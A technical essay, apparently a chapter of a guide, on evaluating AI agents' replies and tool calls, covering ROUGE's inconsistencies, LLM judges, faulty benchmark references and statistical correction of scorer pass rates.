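The same ROUGE variant can give different scores in different software packages. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing about scientific citations, replaced Hugging Face's version of ROUGE with files2rouge. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by about three points for the same outputs, mainly because files2rouge applies stemming by default and Hugging Face's version does not. Differences in tokenisation and in the removal of common words also contributed.

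A three-point difference between ROUGE packages could reverse the ranking of two models if different papers scored them with different packages. It could also change the result of a test in daily use, since a reply that failed with a score of 0.78 might score 0.81 and pass after a change of package.

The German study tried to reproduce published results and came within 0.5 points of the expected score only once, although some of the models were publicly available. The differences can't all be attributed to the software, because a different selection of test articles or different generation settings would also change the score. For their own scores, the researchers reported the package and its version number, replaced the default stemmer with a German one, and estimated the uncertainty from 2,000 random resamples of the test set.

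Anyone who publishes a ROUGE score should at least state the package and version, the variant, whether the score is recall or F1, how word endings and common words were treated, and how several references were combined. Rudd and colleagues add that an average of exactly 0 or 1 over a large dataset usually means something has gone wrong in the code.

### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers usually test ROUGE by checking whether it ranks texts in the same order as human raters do. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ROUGE and other measures with human ratings on seven datasets, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no relation, and 0.5 means that about three pairs in four are in the same order.

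| Dataset | Source texts | Items apparently compared | τ with accuracy | τ with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | News | System averages | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Arxiv | Scientific papers | System averages | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| GovReport | Government reports | System averages | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| TLDR | Reddit posts | Single summaries | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| QAGS-XSUM | News | Single summaries | −0.08 | Not rated |
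| QAGS-CNN/DM | News | Single summaries | 0.23 | Not rated |
| PatentSumEval | Patents | System averages | 0.80 | 0.74 |

These figures are for ROUGE-1. Accuracy means that the summary adds nothing false, and coverage means that it includes what matters. The third column is inferred from the significance tests. On TLDR, a τ as small as 0.08 is highly significant, which requires thousands of items. On the patents, a τ of 0.80 isn't significant, so there can only have been a few items.

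Nguyen and colleagues describe overlap measures as having weak or negative correlations with human ratings, but "weak to moderate" would be more accurate for ROUGE. The most negative statistically significant correlation, −0.61 for accuracy on the scientific papers, was for BLEU, and ROUGE-L reached 0.55 for accuracy on SummEval. Even so, the results for single summaries are poor. A τ of 0.29 means that ROUGE-1 scores the summary with better coverage higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It was even less useful for coherence, with a τ of 0 on SummEval and 0.08 on TLDR.

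Nguyen and colleagues describe their evaluation as reference-free and mention no human-written summaries in the patent data, so they probably compared each summary with its source document. Because a good summary contains only a small part of a long document's words, these coefficients may understate how well ROUGE works as most developers use it, with a reference of similar length to the summary.

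Agreement with ratings is also only a proxy for usefulness. Reiter (2022), in *why is rouge so popular*, writes that he knows of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is in practice. ROUGE predicted usefulness poorly in a student project he describes, and the little earlier work he knew of hadn't found good correlations either.

### Patents and German law

Patents stand out in the table, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to terminology. Replacing a term in a patent with a near-synonym can change what the patent covers, so a good summary has to keep the original words. For example, where the source defined "RIBS" as "Radio Interface Based Synchronization", one of their models wrote "bribs coordination" in its summary.

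The explanation is plausible, but the result is weak evidence for it. The study lists six models, but six systems can't produce a τ of 0.80 without ties. A τ of 0.80 is possible with five systems, if both rankings put nine of the ten pairs in the same order. If five systems were ranked at random, τ would be at least 0.80 or at most −0.80 about 8% of the time.

Other results from the same patents also count against it. BLEU rewards matching terms too, but its correlation with accuracy was −0.80. A readability formula that uses only word and sentence lengths also had a correlation of −0.80, so a few differences in style between the systems could produce correlations this large. The paper's error analysis also describes three models that copied long passages and so had high ROUGE scores but low clarity ratings, which is hard to reconcile with the table's positive τ of 0.60 between ROUGE-1 and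 clarity.

A study of legal exams gives ROUGE better support. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three people graded each of 45 solutions to German law cases without knowing where it came from. Each of the 15 cases had one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI, and one by a language model. ROUGE correlated with the average grade at r = 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. If the solutions were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 0.48 to 0.81.

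Sentence embeddings, which turn a whole text into one vector and compare vectors, reached only 0.32. That figure comes from just 22 of the solutions, however. The 15 solutions by language models allow a fairer comparison because all the measures covered them:

| Measure | What it compares | r with human grades, 15 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| MoverScore | Vectors for individual words | 0.85 |
| ROUGE | Words | 0.68 |
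| BERTScore | Vectors for individual words | 0.59 |
| Sentence embeddings | One vector for each text | −0.01 |

MoverScore also uses vectors and did better than ROUGE, so comparing meanings can work. The sentence embeddings may have failed because a single vector can't hold the details of a solution of a thousand words or more. With only 15 solutions, though, the order of the top three measures could easily change.

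Nagl and colleagues suggest that ROUGE works here because German legal solutions follow a template. The writer states a rule, defines its terms, applies them to the facts and gives the result, citing particular statutes along the way. A good solution therefore shares many words with the reference. The graders also marked against that reference, so their marks should partly agree with ROUGE.

The same benchmark includes short questions about legal principles, which partly test the terminology explanation. If fixed legal vocabulary were enough, ROUGE should work on these answers too, but its correlation with the scores of an LLM judge was only 0.25 over 6,365 short answers, compared with 0.69 over 180 long solutions and 0.52 over 6,959 solutions to published exams. The judge used a simpler marking scheme for the short answers, which may account for part of the gap. Each short question asks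 for a yes or no with reasons, so a wrong answer can use nearly all the right vocabulary, as the false stock report does.

This suggests that ROUGE needs long answers with a predictable structure, where each issue the writer covers adds matching words. Length explains part of the result, since the correlation with human grades fell but didn't disappear when the researchers controlled for it. Grading against a reference probably also helps, but it can't explain the result for patents, where raters judged the summaries against the source.

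Most agents' replies are closer to the short legal answers than to the exam solutions. If a reply must include a few technical terms, a developer can check for each one by exact match and also see which are missing.

### ROUGE as the label for hallucinations

A hallucination detector gives each answer a suspicion score without seeing the reference. To test the detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Human labels are expensive, so many researchers have labelled an answer wrong whenever its ROUGE-L was below a fixed threshold.

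*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this practice with a threshold of 0.3. Three people labelled each of 200 answers that a Mistral model gave to questions from Google searches. ROUGE caught 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers it marked as wrong were wrong. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and an LLM judge disagreed, so the error rate in ordinary use would be lower.

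*The Illusion of Progress* takes its threshold of 0.3 from earlier work, but other researchers have used different thresholds. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, list several papers that used ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5. According to their list, the paper cited for 0.3 applied that threshold instead to SQuAD's F1, which ignores word order. They also had people label 450 answers and found that ROUGE-L's agreement with those labels depended heavily on the threshold. The best threshold changed with the task and with how wordy the answers were.

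The formula for the highest possible F1 explains much of this. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. A 100-token answer can't reach 0.3 unless the reference has at least 18 tokens. A typical reference answer is a name or a date, so length alone determined the label for a long answer.

This is a bigger problem than added noise because it can favour some detectors over others. The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Santilli and colleagues show that labelling errors unrelated to the detector pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. But if the same factor affects both the labels and the detector, some methods gain an unfair advantage.

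Length is one such factor, because many detectors give longer answers higher suspicion scores and ROUGE-L marks longer answers as wrong. The two therefore agree on long answers even when those answers are right. In Santilli and colleagues' experiments, using answer length as the suspicion score did well under ROUGE-style labels but came last when language models supplied the labels.

*The Illusion of Progress* found that replacing ROUGE with an LLM judge had large effects on the measured performance of published methods. For answers by Mistral, the AUROC of perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words were under the model, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

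The ranking of the methods also changed. For answers by a Llama model, the eRank method had the best average AUROC under ROUGE labels but only the fourth best of six under the judge's labels. But three of the six methods had slightly or clearly higher averages for Llama under the judge's labels than under ROUGE labels.

Repeating text produced a similar distortion. When the researchers duplicated sentences in the answers, which left the facts unchanged, the measured AUROC on one dataset rose from 0.852 to 0.964. Under ROUGE-L, an answer identical to the reference scores 1, the same answer written twice scores 0.67, and five copies score 0.33.

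ROUGE recall does not penalize an answer for its length. Santilli and colleagues found that ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 agreed with human judgments better than any other overlap measure they tested. This rule passes an answer only if it contains every word of the reference in the same order, though other words may come between them. Like a substring search, which it closely resembles, it lets a model pass by listing several candidate answers. It would also pass the stock report with "not" added.

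Some of ROUGE's errors come from the threshold rather than from the score. *The Illusion of Progress* tested how well several measures ranked answers from worst to best, using an LLM judge's labels as the standard. ROUGE had an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, higher than BERTScore, BLEU and two measures designed to check facts. A score can therefore rank short answers fairly well even when no single threshold suits all of them.

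### Comparing systems and judging one reply

Lin's original tests compared summarisation systems by their average scores, as Oliva and colleagues point out. Averaging makes it much easier to tell which system is better. Suppose one agent's replies have an average ROUGE-1 of 0.60 and another's have 0.55, both with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the scores are normally distributed, a single reply from the first agent will score higher than a single reply from the second about 59% of the time. With 100 replies from each, the first agent's average will be higher about 99% of the time.

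The German legal exams show the same pattern. For individual solutions by language models, ROUGE scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the LLM judge's scores. When Nagl and colleagues averaged the scores for each of the 12 systems, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.88. The systems ranged from very weak to very strong, and Nagl and colleagues note that ranking them by overlap would keep the broad groups but change the order in the middle.

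Averaging scores evens out the effect of random differences in wording, but not of consistent ones. If every reference says "Your order was placed" and one agent always writes "I bought", that agent loses points on every task, and a larger test set makes the wrong result look more certain. Nguyen and colleagues cite a larger case, in which people clearly preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of older models trained for the task, although GPT-3's ROUGE scores were much lower.

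The problem is likely to grow as models improve. Oliva and colleagues describe research in which automatic measures could identify poor systems but not reliably separate average ones from good ones. Another study found that the ROUGE variants gave conflicting results more often on highly rated summaries. ROUGE is therefore least reliable when a developer is choosing between two capable models.

### What ROUGE can still detect

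ROUGE is still useful for noticing that an agent's answers have changed, if the developer treats a low score as a reason to check the answer and not as a failure. Even an unchanged agent can score well below ADK's default threshold, as one did in Google's tutorial, so the normal range has to come from the agent's own scores. A developer could run the unchanged agent several times on each task, record the lowest score, and inspect later replies that fall below it.

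The table shows how much different changes to the stock reference affect ROUGE-1.

| New reply | ROUGE-1 against the reference |
|---|---|
| "The weather in Boston is sunny today." | 0.00 |
| The correct paraphrase | 0.48 |
| "Your order for 150 shares" (cut off) | 0.56 |
| Price changed to 557.23 | 0.92 |
| "Not" added | 0.96 |
| Price and number of shares exchanged | 1.00 |

An alarm for low scores would catch the reply about the weather, and probably an empty reply or one in the wrong language. It could miss the reply that breaks off, which scores higher than the correct paraphrase, so a minimum word count is a better test for that fault. It would never catch the last three errors, because those replies are closer to the saved answer than an unchanged agent's replies normally are. For scores close to 1, a list of the words that differ is more informative than the score, and would immediately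 show the added "not".

ROUGE can also measure copying if the developer compares the summary with its source instead of a reference. ROUGE-2 precision is then the share of the summary's pairs of adjacent words that also occur in the source. The patent models that pasted whole sentences together would have scored high on this measure, although it wouldn't show whether those sentences were the important ones.

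Rudd and colleagues also see a use for ROUGE in scoring summaries of reports or logs, when the summaries must follow a set length and style and use particular terms. ROUGE is most defensible there, because wording that differs from the reference may itself be a fault.

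## Using a language model as judge

The stock report with "not" added contradicts its reference, yet its ROUGE-1 score is twice that of the correct paraphrase. Anyone who compared the two reports with the reference would see which one was wrong, and an LLM judge automates that comparison.

### One question, asked five times

ADK's judge for written answers, `final_response_match_v2`, compares the agent's reply with the reference reply and rates it "valid" or "invalid". It should accept different wording and formatting, as well as extra details that are correct. The model rates each reply several times (five in ADK's sample settings), and ADK uses the majority rating. A valid reply scores 1 and an invalid one 0, and ADK averages the scores across turns, as it does for trajectories. With the sample threshold of 0.8, an agent can pass with one invalid reply in five.

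Repeating the question helps because a language model can answer it differently each time. The table shows the effect of taking the majority of five votes if the votes are independent.

| Chance that one verdict is wrong | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 68% |

When the model misreads a particular reply more than half the time, taking a majority vote makes the error more likely. For instance, a judge might usually read the agent's report strictly and decide that "I bought 150 OMEG shares" claims more than "Your order was placed". A majority of five votes would then reject the report more often than a single vote would. The individual votes are worth saving, because a three-to-two split marks a reply that a person should read.

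A jury of different models might seem to solve this, but the models can share the same blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of judge, called a decision model, on ratings against written criteria. In 84 cases the decision model was confident and wrong. The median rating of three language models was the same wrong answer in 73 of them. (In some of those cases the fault may lie with the label that counted as correct.)

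The reference also limits what a judge can check. Suppose the agent's report added that the user had 12,000 dollars left in the account. The judge should accept extra details if they are correct, but the reference doesn't show whether this one is. ADK has a separate check for such claims. It splits the reply into sentences and asks a model whether the instructions, the user's request or the tool results support each one. The score is the share of sentences that have support or don't need it. At the 0.8 threshold in ADK's example, a five-sentence reply would still pass if one sentence gave an invented balance, so a developer who cares about invented figures should require 1.0.

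### Judges of written answers tend to be strict

Two comparisons with human labels found that judges rejected correct answers far more often than they accepted wrong ones. In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026), people checked 57 verdicts that Gemini 2.0 Flash had reached by comparing answers with references. The judge had rejected eight correct answers and accepted one wrong answer, so 84% of its verdicts were right.

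*Beyond Case Law* (2026) checked a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against those of human raters. The judge agreed with the raters on 88.3% of answers. It wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers, which was 15% of those the raters considered correct, and wrongly passed 0.9%, which was 3% of those they considered wrong.

Some of the rejected legal answers were consistent with the official answer but less specific. Whether that is an error depends on what the user needs. For example, "June 2026" is too vague for a user who needs the exact date of a flight. The developer can settle many such cases in advance by giving the judge a list of the details that an answer must contain.

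### Judging the arguments of a tool call

AST matching works badly for arguments that a model can phrase in many ways. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) used a judge in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* because many of the tools in their workplace tasks take ordinary language as input. The judge scores a call 1 if it is functionally equivalent to the reference call and 0 if it is not.

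Their method of selecting calls would be risky for the stock order. If the reference has one call to a tool, their scorer compares it with the agent's last call to that tool. This gives the agent credit for correcting a mistake, which makes sense for a search. But an agent that bought 1,500 shares and then placed a second order for 150 would also get full marks for `place_order`.

A more structured judge comes from Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *PluginEval*, a Chinese-language benchmark of 3,000 requests. The judge, GPT-5.2, receives the user's request, the agent's calls and the reference calls, and works in three stages:

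1. Tool alignment: match the agent's calls with the reference calls by exact tool name, and record any tool that appears on only one side.
2. Argument filtering: set aside any pair in which either call has no arguments.
3. Semantic verification: for each remaining pair, decide whether the arguments mean the same, and return 1 or 0 with a short reason.

The third stage allows aliases, format differences and equivalent numbers or types, so `amount="150"` would match `amount=150`. It is strict about time, so a range with two different dates doesn't match a reference with a single date. This rule could visibly affect the scores, because temporal errors were the most common argument errors for all five models that Xu and colleagues tested, at 8% to 10% of the requests that needed a tool.

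Each stage needs care when a developer adapts it to other tasks. The first stage compares sets of tool names, so it can't detect that an agent placed the same order twice. The second stage would skip the pair if an agent called `place_order` with no arguments, and skipped pairs must not count as passes. The third stage allows aliases, so it could accept a company's name where the tool needs its stock code.

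Under the benchmark's rules, the judge also may not add requirements to the reference or accept a call merely because it looks plausible. It may use the user's request to work out whether two values mean the same thing. In the stock task, the user asks to buy at the present market value, which the reference gives as 457.23. A judge without these rules might accept a price of 460 as close enough to the market, but under them it decides only whether the agent's value means 457.23.

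The drawback of the rule is that a wrong reference produces a wrong verdict, as it did in the τ²-Bench task about flight costs. Three people reviewed 300 of PluginEval's references, and each found between 96% and 97% of them valid. About one reference in 30 may therefore be faulty, and a judge that follows its instructions will mark a correct call as wrong in some of those cases.

### Conflicting evidence on arguments

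Xu and colleagues report that their judge is reliable. Agarwal and colleagues tried using a judge to label the tool calls in Switchcraft's training data, but rejected it.

| | PluginEval | Switchcraft |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-5.2 | "A strong LLM", not named |
| Instructions | Compare arguments with the reference only | Not described |
| Evidence | Three reviewers checked 300 verdicts | A short note on rejected designs, with no error rate |
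| Finding | Reviewers agreed with 94% to 97% of all verdicts, and with 88% to 93% of parameter errors | The judge often accepted subtly wrong values |

PluginEval's overall figure makes the judge look better than it is, because 100 of the 300 cases were missed or unnecessary calls, which mostly depend on whether a tool's name is present. All three reviewers agreed with the judge on all of these. On the other 200 cases, which were correct predictions and parameter errors, agreement was between 91.5% and 95.5%.

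The reviewers also probably saw the judge's verdict before they decided. Xu and colleagues write that reviewers verified whether each of the judge's attributions matched the reference outcome, and they don't describe any blind labelling. People are more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own, particularly if it comes with a reason. This could also explain the high agreement among the reviewers.

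Even taken at face value, the two findings could both be true, because they concern different rates. The reviewers disputed 1% to 5% of the predictions that the judge had marked as correct. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, 40 of which contain a subtly wrong value, and the judge accepts all the correct calls and half of the wrong ones. The judge has then missed half of the errors, but only 20 of the 980 calls it accepted are wrong. That is about 2%, which is within the range the reviewers found.

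Neither paper reports the share of subtly wrong calls that the judge accepts. Switchcraft's word "often" suggests that the share was high for its judge. PluginEval's sample can't show the share for GPT-5.2, because Xu and colleagues selected the cases by outcome and didn't start from calls with known errors.

Differences in the settings may explain part of the disagreement. GPT-5.2 could be a better judge than the model Agarwal and colleagues tried, and in PluginEval it answers a narrow question about arguments that already belong to the same tool. We can't tell how much either difference matters without knowing which model Switchcraft used as judge or what instructions it was given.

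Agarwal and colleagues also objected to the cost of a judge and to verdicts that changed between runs. They ran each of the 99,125 requests in their main dataset through eight models, so a judge would have had to label almost 800,000 outputs, or give about four million verdicts if it voted five times on each output. A developer with 200 test cases doesn't have this cost problem.

They still used GPT-4o as a judge for a smaller job, helping to test their revised AST checker. But if GPT-4o had the weakness they found in the other judge, it was poorly suited to testing the riskiest part of the checker, the fallback that accepts strings with similar meanings.

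On this evidence, a judge should score only free-text arguments, such as search queries and email bodies, and exact match should score order types, symbols, prices and amounts.

Some studies use a different scorer for each dataset, which makes results hard to compare across datasets. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge on the APIGen dataset, where one model scored 73%, and AST matching on BFCL, where the same model scored 85%. The gap could come from the tasks, the scorers or both.

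### Counting the points in a summary

A judge can agree with human ratings of summaries much better than ROUGE does if the developer asks it a specific question. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues, 2025) evaluates systems that condense many arguments from one side of a debate into a few key points. Four annotators counted how many of the reference points each system's output covered, counting partial coverage as half. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini nearly the same instructions plus a worked example, and averaged its counts over 10 runs.

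They calculated each measure's correlation with the average human score across all the debates pooled together. They also calculated it separately for each side of each debate and averaged the results.

| Measure of coverage | All debates pooled | Within each side of a debate |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Best trained matching model | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| BERTScore | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

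The judge was well ahead either way, but its lead over BERTScore is partly due to a difference in method. The judge counted covered points, as the annotators had, while BERTScore averaged the similarity between each reference point and its closest match. The trained matching models are a fairer comparison because they also count covered points. Within each debate, the best of them came within 0.10 of the judge.

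The judge's figures come from the best of nine temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is), which the researchers compared on the same summaries. The choice of setting hardly matters, since even the worst gave a pooled correlation above 0.72. A bigger limitation is that the test covered only three debate topics. Altemeyer and colleagues also report an average correlation of 0.70 between pairs of annotators. The judge's 0.77 is higher, but that doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a person, because its scores were compared with the average of up to four people's counts, which is less noisy than any one person's count.

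At the setting that worked best, the judge took about 14 minutes to score the coverage of the summaries, while ROUGE-1 took less than half a second. The judge is fast enough for a weekly test, but it could be too slow for one that runs after every change to an agent's code.

Counting covered points would catch the false stock report if one of the points was that the order went through. The judge could check that point while code checked the symbol, the price and the number of shares. But the count doesn't detect false additions. A summary with every reference point and two invented ones would get full marks, so it also needs to be checked against the source.

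### Twenty-three runs of the same benchmark

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench, the benchmark with the highest error rate in their audit, 23 times with the same agent and settings. The score on its 95 tasks ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks. The mean was 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

The scorer calls a language model twice for each task. The first call uses only the text of the task to write a list of key points that a successful run should satisfy, and the second judges the run against that list. Because the list is new every time, the same behaviour can pass in one run and fail in the next. The scorer uses the human-written steps for each task only if the first call fails. PluginEval, by contrast, keeps the criteria fixed and does not allow the judge to add to them. The default judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model than the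 one recommended in the benchmark's paper.

Only part of the spread comes from the judge, because the agent also redid the tasks each time and may have done them better in some runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge this. To measure the judge's effect alone, a developer could save one set of runs and score it repeatedly, first with fixed criteria and then with new ones.

The combination's totals had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across runs, slightly more than the 4.7 points expected if every task independently had a 69.4% chance of passing in each run. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and an agent that always passed the easy ones and always failed the hard ones would have steadier totals. Either a large share of the tasks changed result from run to run, or something affected whole runs at once, such as a tool that was out of service.

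With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, the scores of two equally good agents, each run once, would differ by more than 7.6 points about one time in three. Averaging five runs for each agent would reduce the 7.6 points to 3.4. Having the judge vote several times on each verdict would help less, because all the votes would use the same newly written criteria.

### Letting the state check decide first

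Vaghasiya and colleagues built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, to limit what a judge can decide. After each turn, code checks the state of a simulated environment against a list of conditions, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains a new event. If any required condition is false, the run fails whatever the judge decides. The judge assesses only what the state can't show, such as whether the agent followed policy or gave the user a proper confirmation, and can fail a run that met the conditions.

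In the stock task, an agent that wrote a fluent report about an order it never placed would fail before the judge saw the report. If the order was in the account, the judge would still read the report and could fail the run if the report contained the extra "not".

The researchers tested six models on 70 tasks each and compared the judge's 420 verdicts with those of experts who had read the full records. The verdicts matched in 401 cases, or 95.5%. In the other 19, the judge gave a fail where the experts gave a pass.

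These results are mostly evidence about the state checks. 348 runs passed the checks and 346 passed in the final score, so the judge changed only two verdicts, and at least 17 of the 19 false fails must have come from the checks. Preventing the judge from overriding a failed check protects against false passes, but it also means that a run the checks wrongly fail stays failed.

The absence of false passes is encouraging, but the experts failed only 55 runs, so the true rate of false passes could still be as high as about 5%. Also, 29 of those runs were by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose failures may have been easy to detect.

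Vaghasiya and colleagues, who developed Tool-Veritas, also ran the audit in which other benchmarks agreed with experts less often than Tool-Veritas did. Tool-Veritas used different tasks and mostly different models from those benchmarks, and its developers could write tasks whose results were easy to check. They treat the higher agreement as support for their design, not as a controlled comparison between benchmarks.

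Even 95.5% agreement left room for a misleading ranking, because the false fails weren't spread evenly across the models.

| Model | Passed by benchmark | Passed by experts | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-4.6 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 | 4 |

Sonnet completed eight more tasks than GPT-4o-mini according to the benchmark, but two more according to the experts, who also found that MiniMax did as well as Sonnet.

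## Setting thresholds and testing the scorer

We only know that Tool-Veritas gave a misleading ranking because experts labelled the same runs. A developer can test any scorer this way, by comparing its scores with human labels. The references need checking first because any of them could be wrong, as one was in τ²-Bench's flight-cost task.

### Auditing the references

ConFETTI, one of the datasets used for Switchcraft, has 506 entries from conversations that people wrote. Agarwal and colleagues noticed wrong references in their early results and reviewed the whole dataset. They corrected 71 references and clarified the user's request in 86 entries. Nineteen entries needed both changes, so they changed 138 entries in all, or 27% of the dataset.

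In 21 of the 71 wrong references, the function was right but a value was wrong. One user asked for the balance of a savings account, but the reference had the checking account number. Another 14 references called the wrong function.

All but one of the 86 clarifications concerned dates without a year. For example, a user asks to fly on 25 December and the reference has `2023-12-25`, but nothing in the conversation points to 2023. Exact match fails both a model that chooses the next 25 December and one that asks which year the user means. Agarwal and colleagues added the year to the request. A developer writing new tests could instead put a fixed current date in the agent's instructions and leave the year out of the request, which is closer to how people talk about travel.

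To find the errors, Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-5 each conversation, the available functions and the reference. A person then accepted, declined or edited each correction GPT-5 suggested. However, nobody reviewed the entries GPT-5 did not flag, so any errors it missed remain. Six of the eight models they later compared also belong to the GPT-5 family and may share its weaknesses. Reading a random sample of the unflagged entries would give an estimate of how many errors GPT-5 missed.

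Another way to find wrong references is to look for tasks where several models agree with each other but not with the reference. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) did this for BIRD and Spider, two benchmarks in which models write database queries. If four models are each right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all four give the same wrong answer is at most 0.35⁴, or 1.5%. Real models share some mistakes, so the true figure is higher.

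On 298 human-checked tasks, a majority vote of four models found wrong references with an F1 of 0.89. The full system, which learns which model to trust for each kind of query, reached 0.92. Most developers could therefore start with the vote.

Zhou and colleagues also checked 200 random BIRD references by hand and found 68 wrong, 47 of which were still wrong after an expert review by the benchmark's maintainers. Using their system, they estimate an error rate of about 37% for BIRD and 27% for Spider. Other audits of the two benchmarks range from 7% to over 50%, partly because they define errors differently. At a 37% error rate, they estimate that a gap of up to 5.09 points between two systems on BIRD isn't reliable, and BIRD's top systems are only one to three points apart.

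### Comparing the scorer with people

Once the references are sound, the developer can have people label a sample of outputs and run the scorer on the same sample. Suppose they label 200 outputs and get this result:

| | People say correct | People say wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer passes | 96 | 4 |
| Scorer fails | 24 | 76 |
| Total | 120 | 80 |

The scorer's verdicts match people's on 172 of the 200 outputs, or 86%. As with exact match in *Inside-Out*, this figure depends on the mix of correct and wrong outputs, so separate rates for each are more useful. The scorer passes 80% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones.

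The labellers shouldn't see the scorer's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of product and film recommendations, reports as a weakness that its own labellers saw the scorer's verdict.

### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose the scorer then passes 65% of a larger, unlabelled set. This figure includes some wrong outputs and leaves out many correct ones. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. Write θ for the share of outputs that are really correct, s for the share of correct outputs that pass, and f for the share of wrong outputs that pass. Then:

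```
pass rate = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f
θ         = (pass rate − f) / (s − f)
```

In the example, θ = (0.65 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.80, so about 80% of the outputs are correct. The raw pass rate is 15 points too low because this scorer produces many more false fails than false passes.

The estimate has a wide margin of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that allows for error in both the labelled sample and the larger set. If the larger set has 1,000 outputs, the 95% interval is 72% to 90%. Even an unlimited number of unlabelled outputs would narrow it only to 73–89%, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating s from 120 correct outputs.

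Lee and colleagues also describe a case in which about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide, but it is a poor guide for most developers. The pass rate and the rate of false passes are both 30%, so the corrected accuracy is 0, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below 0.

Very small samples can make the correction useless. In the audit of recommendations, the film dataset had only three labelled examples of recommendations outside the catalogue, and three of the dataset's four corrected rates were below zero.

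The correction also assumes that s and f are the same in the larger set as in the labelled sample. They could differ if the larger set has different tasks, or if the developer has changed the agent's instructions and its replies have become longer.

It also fails if the developer picks outputs to label by their verdicts. Suppose the developer chose 100 passes and 100 fails from the larger set. The counts in the table would be the same, but they would now show that 96% of passes and 24% of fails are correct. The right estimate would be 0.65 × 0.96 + 0.35 × 0.24 = 71%, not 80%.

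### How a comparison can reverse

The assumption is most dangerous when a developer compares two agents. For example, agent A may be right more often than agent B but use unusual wording, so the scorer rejects more of its correct outputs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Really correct | 80% | 75% |
| Correct outputs that pass | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 5% | 5% |
| Pass rate | 57% | 69% |
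| Corrected with shared rates of 80% and 5% | 69% | 85% |
| Corrected with each agent's own rates | 80% | 75% |

The raw scores put the worse agent 12 points ahead. Applying the same correction to both agents divides that gap by 0.75, which widens it to 16 points. The order is right only when each agent's score is corrected with its own rates.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real example among biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. The correction with shared rates widened that gap to 33 points.

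Using separate rates for each model didn't fix the comparison. For Gemma's answers, s − f was only 0.09, so the judge barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the corrected difference could have been anywhere from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ starts from the accuracy in each model's labelled sample and uses the judge only to refine it. It put the right model ahead, but its estimate of the gap, about 15 points, was too large.

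Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model, along with the difference between the two values. A large difference is a clear warning against using the same rates for both models, but a small one doesn't prove that doing so is safe. On maths questions, the difference could have been due to chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet correcting both with the same rates put Gemma behind by 9 points.

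A developer should therefore label outputs from every agent in the comparison. About 100 from each would usually reveal a difference as large as the one between A and B.

### Setting a threshold from costs

A fixed threshold such as ADK's 0.8 for ROUGE-1 can't reflect how serious each kind of error is for a particular developer. The developer might lose only a few minutes reading a false fail, but might release an agent that gives users wrong prices because of a false pass.

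With the labelled outputs, you can choose the threshold mostly by calculation. For each possible threshold, you count both kinds of error, multiply each count by its weight and add the results. Suppose the 200 outputs give the counts below, and a false fail has a weight of 1.

| Threshold | False fails | False passes | Total if a false pass costs 1 | Costs 10 | Costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
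| 0.4 | 6 | 20 | **26** | 206 | 1,006 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 4 | 28 | **64** | 224 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 1 | 61 | 70 | **110** |

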